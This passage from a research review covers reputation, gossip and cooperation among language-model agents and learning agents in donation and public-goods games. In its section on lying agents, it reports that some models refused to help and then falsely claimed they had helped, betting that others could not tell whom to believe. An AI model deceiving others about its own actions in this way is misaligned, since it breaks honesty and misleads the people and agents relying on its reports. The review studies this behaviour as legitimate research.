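Asking a model to consider what it would have done in the donor's place had no consistent effect. Phi-4 excused 84% of justified refusals, up from 53%, which was enough to meet the condition for stability, but Llama 3.1 8B judged everyone more harshly. When asked what would happen if everybody judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B rated donors who had helped a good person as good only 2% of the time, down from 85%.

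### Judging people in groups of three

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a player meets two others at once, one of whom may be good and the other bad. They used a public goods game in which each of three players can pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally. They checked all 262,144 combinations of a third-order assessment rule and an action rule, assuming public reputations and error rates of 2%. The 128 best combinations extend the logic of the leading eight to a rule they call "all good, help; one bad, halt": players contribute when both others are good, and a good player who withholds because exactly one of the others is bad stays good.

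Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, 50 times for each case. They called contributing and withholding X and Y, so that words such as "cooperate" wouldn't suggest the answer. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much as image scoring does. The researchers also tried adding either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or a note that withholding can be a legitimate way to deter free riders. With either addition, both models were more willing to excuse a player who withheld from two bad players. They excused withholding in a minority of cases when only one of the other two players was bad.

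Their reluctance is understandable, because withholding also hurts the good player. With R = 2, a contribution is worth 2/3 to each member of the group, so a player who withholds to punish one cheat also deprives the good player of 2/3. Under the theory, players must withhold anyway, because a cheat who meets mostly good people would otherwise almost always get help.

Wei and colleagues included errors in their theory, but their prompts always gave the models each player's correct label and act. Neither the theory nor the test covers private opinions.

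### Agents that gossip about each other

A model's judgment of a story doesn't show how the model will act when its own payoff is at stake. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had language-model agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. They told each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff, and no two agents met again after a round. After each act, the recipient posted a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism, and every agent could read all earlier messages.

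Zhu and colleagues compared this with a game without gossip and with two versions in which recipients could post only a 0 or a 1. In one version the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, but in the other nobody told them what the digits meant. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No gossip | Open gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
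| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |

Gossip clearly made the difference between helping and refusing. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that binary signals can't fully replace open-ended gossip, but the evidence is weaker. Once the agents knew what the digits meant, four of the eight models helped about as often as with open gossip, or slightly more. The other four helped less, but the results varied widely between the five runs of each version. Qwen3-235B's 69%, for example, has a standard error of 24 points. Agreement on what a signal means seems to matter more than rich language, and ordinary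 words such as "selfish" already have an agreed meaning.

The reasoning models responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to value each round's payoff at a tenth of the previous round's, below the c/b of 0.2 that cooperation requires. Under this instruction, o4-mini helped 1% of the time, while GPT-4o Mini still helped every time.

It is harder to tell which assessment rule the agents used. They mostly praised help and either criticized refusals or described them neutrally. That fits image scoring, simple standing and stern judging equally well as long as most recipients are good. The study doesn't separate verdicts on donors who refused a known cheat. Its set-up also makes justified refusals hard to defend. If Anna refuses Ben because of his bad record, Ben writes the only report on her, and he has an incentive to complain. Other agents could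 look up the messages about Ben and excuse her, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

The games were also short, with each agent acting as donor only four times. Even under image scoring with donors failing 2% of the time, 92% of labels are still good after four rounds, so the damage known from theory would hardly have had time to appear.

### When agents lie

Zhu and colleagues tested false reports by adding two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and made up complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the pair.

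Agents coped less well when donors could post reports about themselves. The DeepSeek reasoning model and o4-mini still helped at least 94% of the time and almost always told the truth. But in three of the eight models, helping fell sharply, from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2, and from 69% to 0% with Qwen3-235B. Donors using these three models often refused to help and then claimed they had. In one case, Qwen3-235B's written reasoning included the point that the recipient would contradict the claim, but that others might not know whom to believe. The drops in helping are at odds with Zhu and colleagues' description of gossip as robust to untruthful reports.

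Recipients always saw correctly what the donor had done, so the study doesn't test misperception. It also provides little evidence about private disagreement, because all agents read the same messages.

### Choosing partners by reputation

Cooperation is easier to sustain when agents can leave a bad partner. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system in which 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o Mini, decided whom to stay connected to. Each agent kept a written opinion and a score for the others it knew, and gossiped when pleased or displeased. The agents played three games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a choice of whether to join an energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which partners could honour or exploit the investment. The table shows the cooperation rate at the end of each game.

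| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points, because agents could mostly rely on their own experience. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive.

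These results don't show that reputation alone can sustain cooperation among selfish strangers. Ren and colleagues made some agents prosocial from the start, and partners could meet repeatedly, so direct reciprocity may explain part of the effect. An agent could also avoid a cheat by cutting the connection instead of publicly refusing to help, so it rarely had to justify a refusal. The agents kept private opinions, but Ren and colleagues didn't measure how far these diverged and didn't add misperceived acts or false gossip.

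### Agents that learn by trial and error

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reputation, which may partly explain why they cooperate. Reinforcement learners start without this knowledge and adjust their behaviour to increase a numerical reward. In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues gave such learners public labels. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports that those learners came to cooperate only with an extra reward or when some agents had fixed strategies.

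Learners can sustain it more easily if they already follow half of the discriminator's rule. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents always refuse recipients they know to be bad, and learn only whether to help good ones. Under image scoring, helping pays if

γq > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing a recipient's label and γ is the weight the agents give to the next payoff relative to the current one. With b/c = 5 and γ = 0.9, they need to know about 22% of labels. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition of 1998 with a discount for impatience. But Leimar and Hammerstein had asked why anyone would refuse the bad under image scoring, and fixing that behaviour in advance leaves the question open. The condition also has no term for errors.

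Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, instead let 15 learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly chosen groups of five. Each agent thought well of those who cooperated and badly of those who defected when it cooperated. If both defected, its opinion stayed the same. The agents then averaged their opinions with those of their neighbours. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether gossip reached only nearby agents or everyone, but defected when there were no reputations.

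The reward explains much of this. Defecting earned an agent 1 more per round, but Wu and Silva also added the agent's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward. An agent that always cooperates can therefore gain up to 2 per round over one that exploits others, even if no other agent treats it better for its reputation. The experiment shows that agents learn to value a reputation when they are rewarded directly for having one, which isn't the same as indirect reciprocity.

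Gossip had more effect in a second game, in which ten agents gathered apples that stopped growing back if they picked too many. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without. When gossip reached everyone, they harvested more sustainably but shared the apples less equally. Agents could also temporarily remove each other from the game. Under Wu and Silva's fixed rule, doing this to an agent in good standing earned a bad opinion, but punishing one with a bad reputation left the attacker's reputation unchanged. All gossip was truthful, and Wu and Silva leave noisy and strategic gossip to future work.

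### Learning what to say about others

In these two studies, the researchers chose the assessment rule. Lin and colleagues let one agent learn how much to help and what to report about donors who had or hadn't helped it. Acts and reports were numbers between 0 and 1, and the other agents followed fixed rules.

Learning is difficult here because a report or an act affects the learner's payoff only through several other agents. Suppose Anna is the learner and helps Ben a little more. Ben then reports on her a little more favourably, and Carla, who reads the report, helps her a little more. Anna first watches the others and models how each one responds, so she can multiply the effects along the chain. If an extra unit of help raises Ben's report by 0.8, an extra unit in the report raises Carla's help by 0.5, and each unit of help is worth 5 to Anna, then Anna gives up 1 and gets back 0.8 × 0.5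 × 5 = 2. The method, called the reciprocity gradient, adds up such effects over all chains and adjusts Anna's behaviour in the direction that increases her payoff.

Anna learns to gossip in the same way. Her reward depends on how her reports affect the way others later treat her, not on whether the reports are accurate. The main test included two other agents. The first helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were good, and the second never helped. Anna reached 99% of the payoff expected under full cooperation, partly by giving the first agent good reports. Agents trained with standard learning methods ended up almost never helping, whatever the recipient's reputation.

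The experiments don't show whether learners would arrive at a first-order or a second-order rule, because only one agent in each population learns and the researchers gave simple standing and stern judging only to the other agents. When Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once in each role, so that agents could benefit from helping only through reputation, the payoff fell to 79%. The learner still helped selectively, but it now reported the same thing about every donor, so its gossip carried no information about who had helped.
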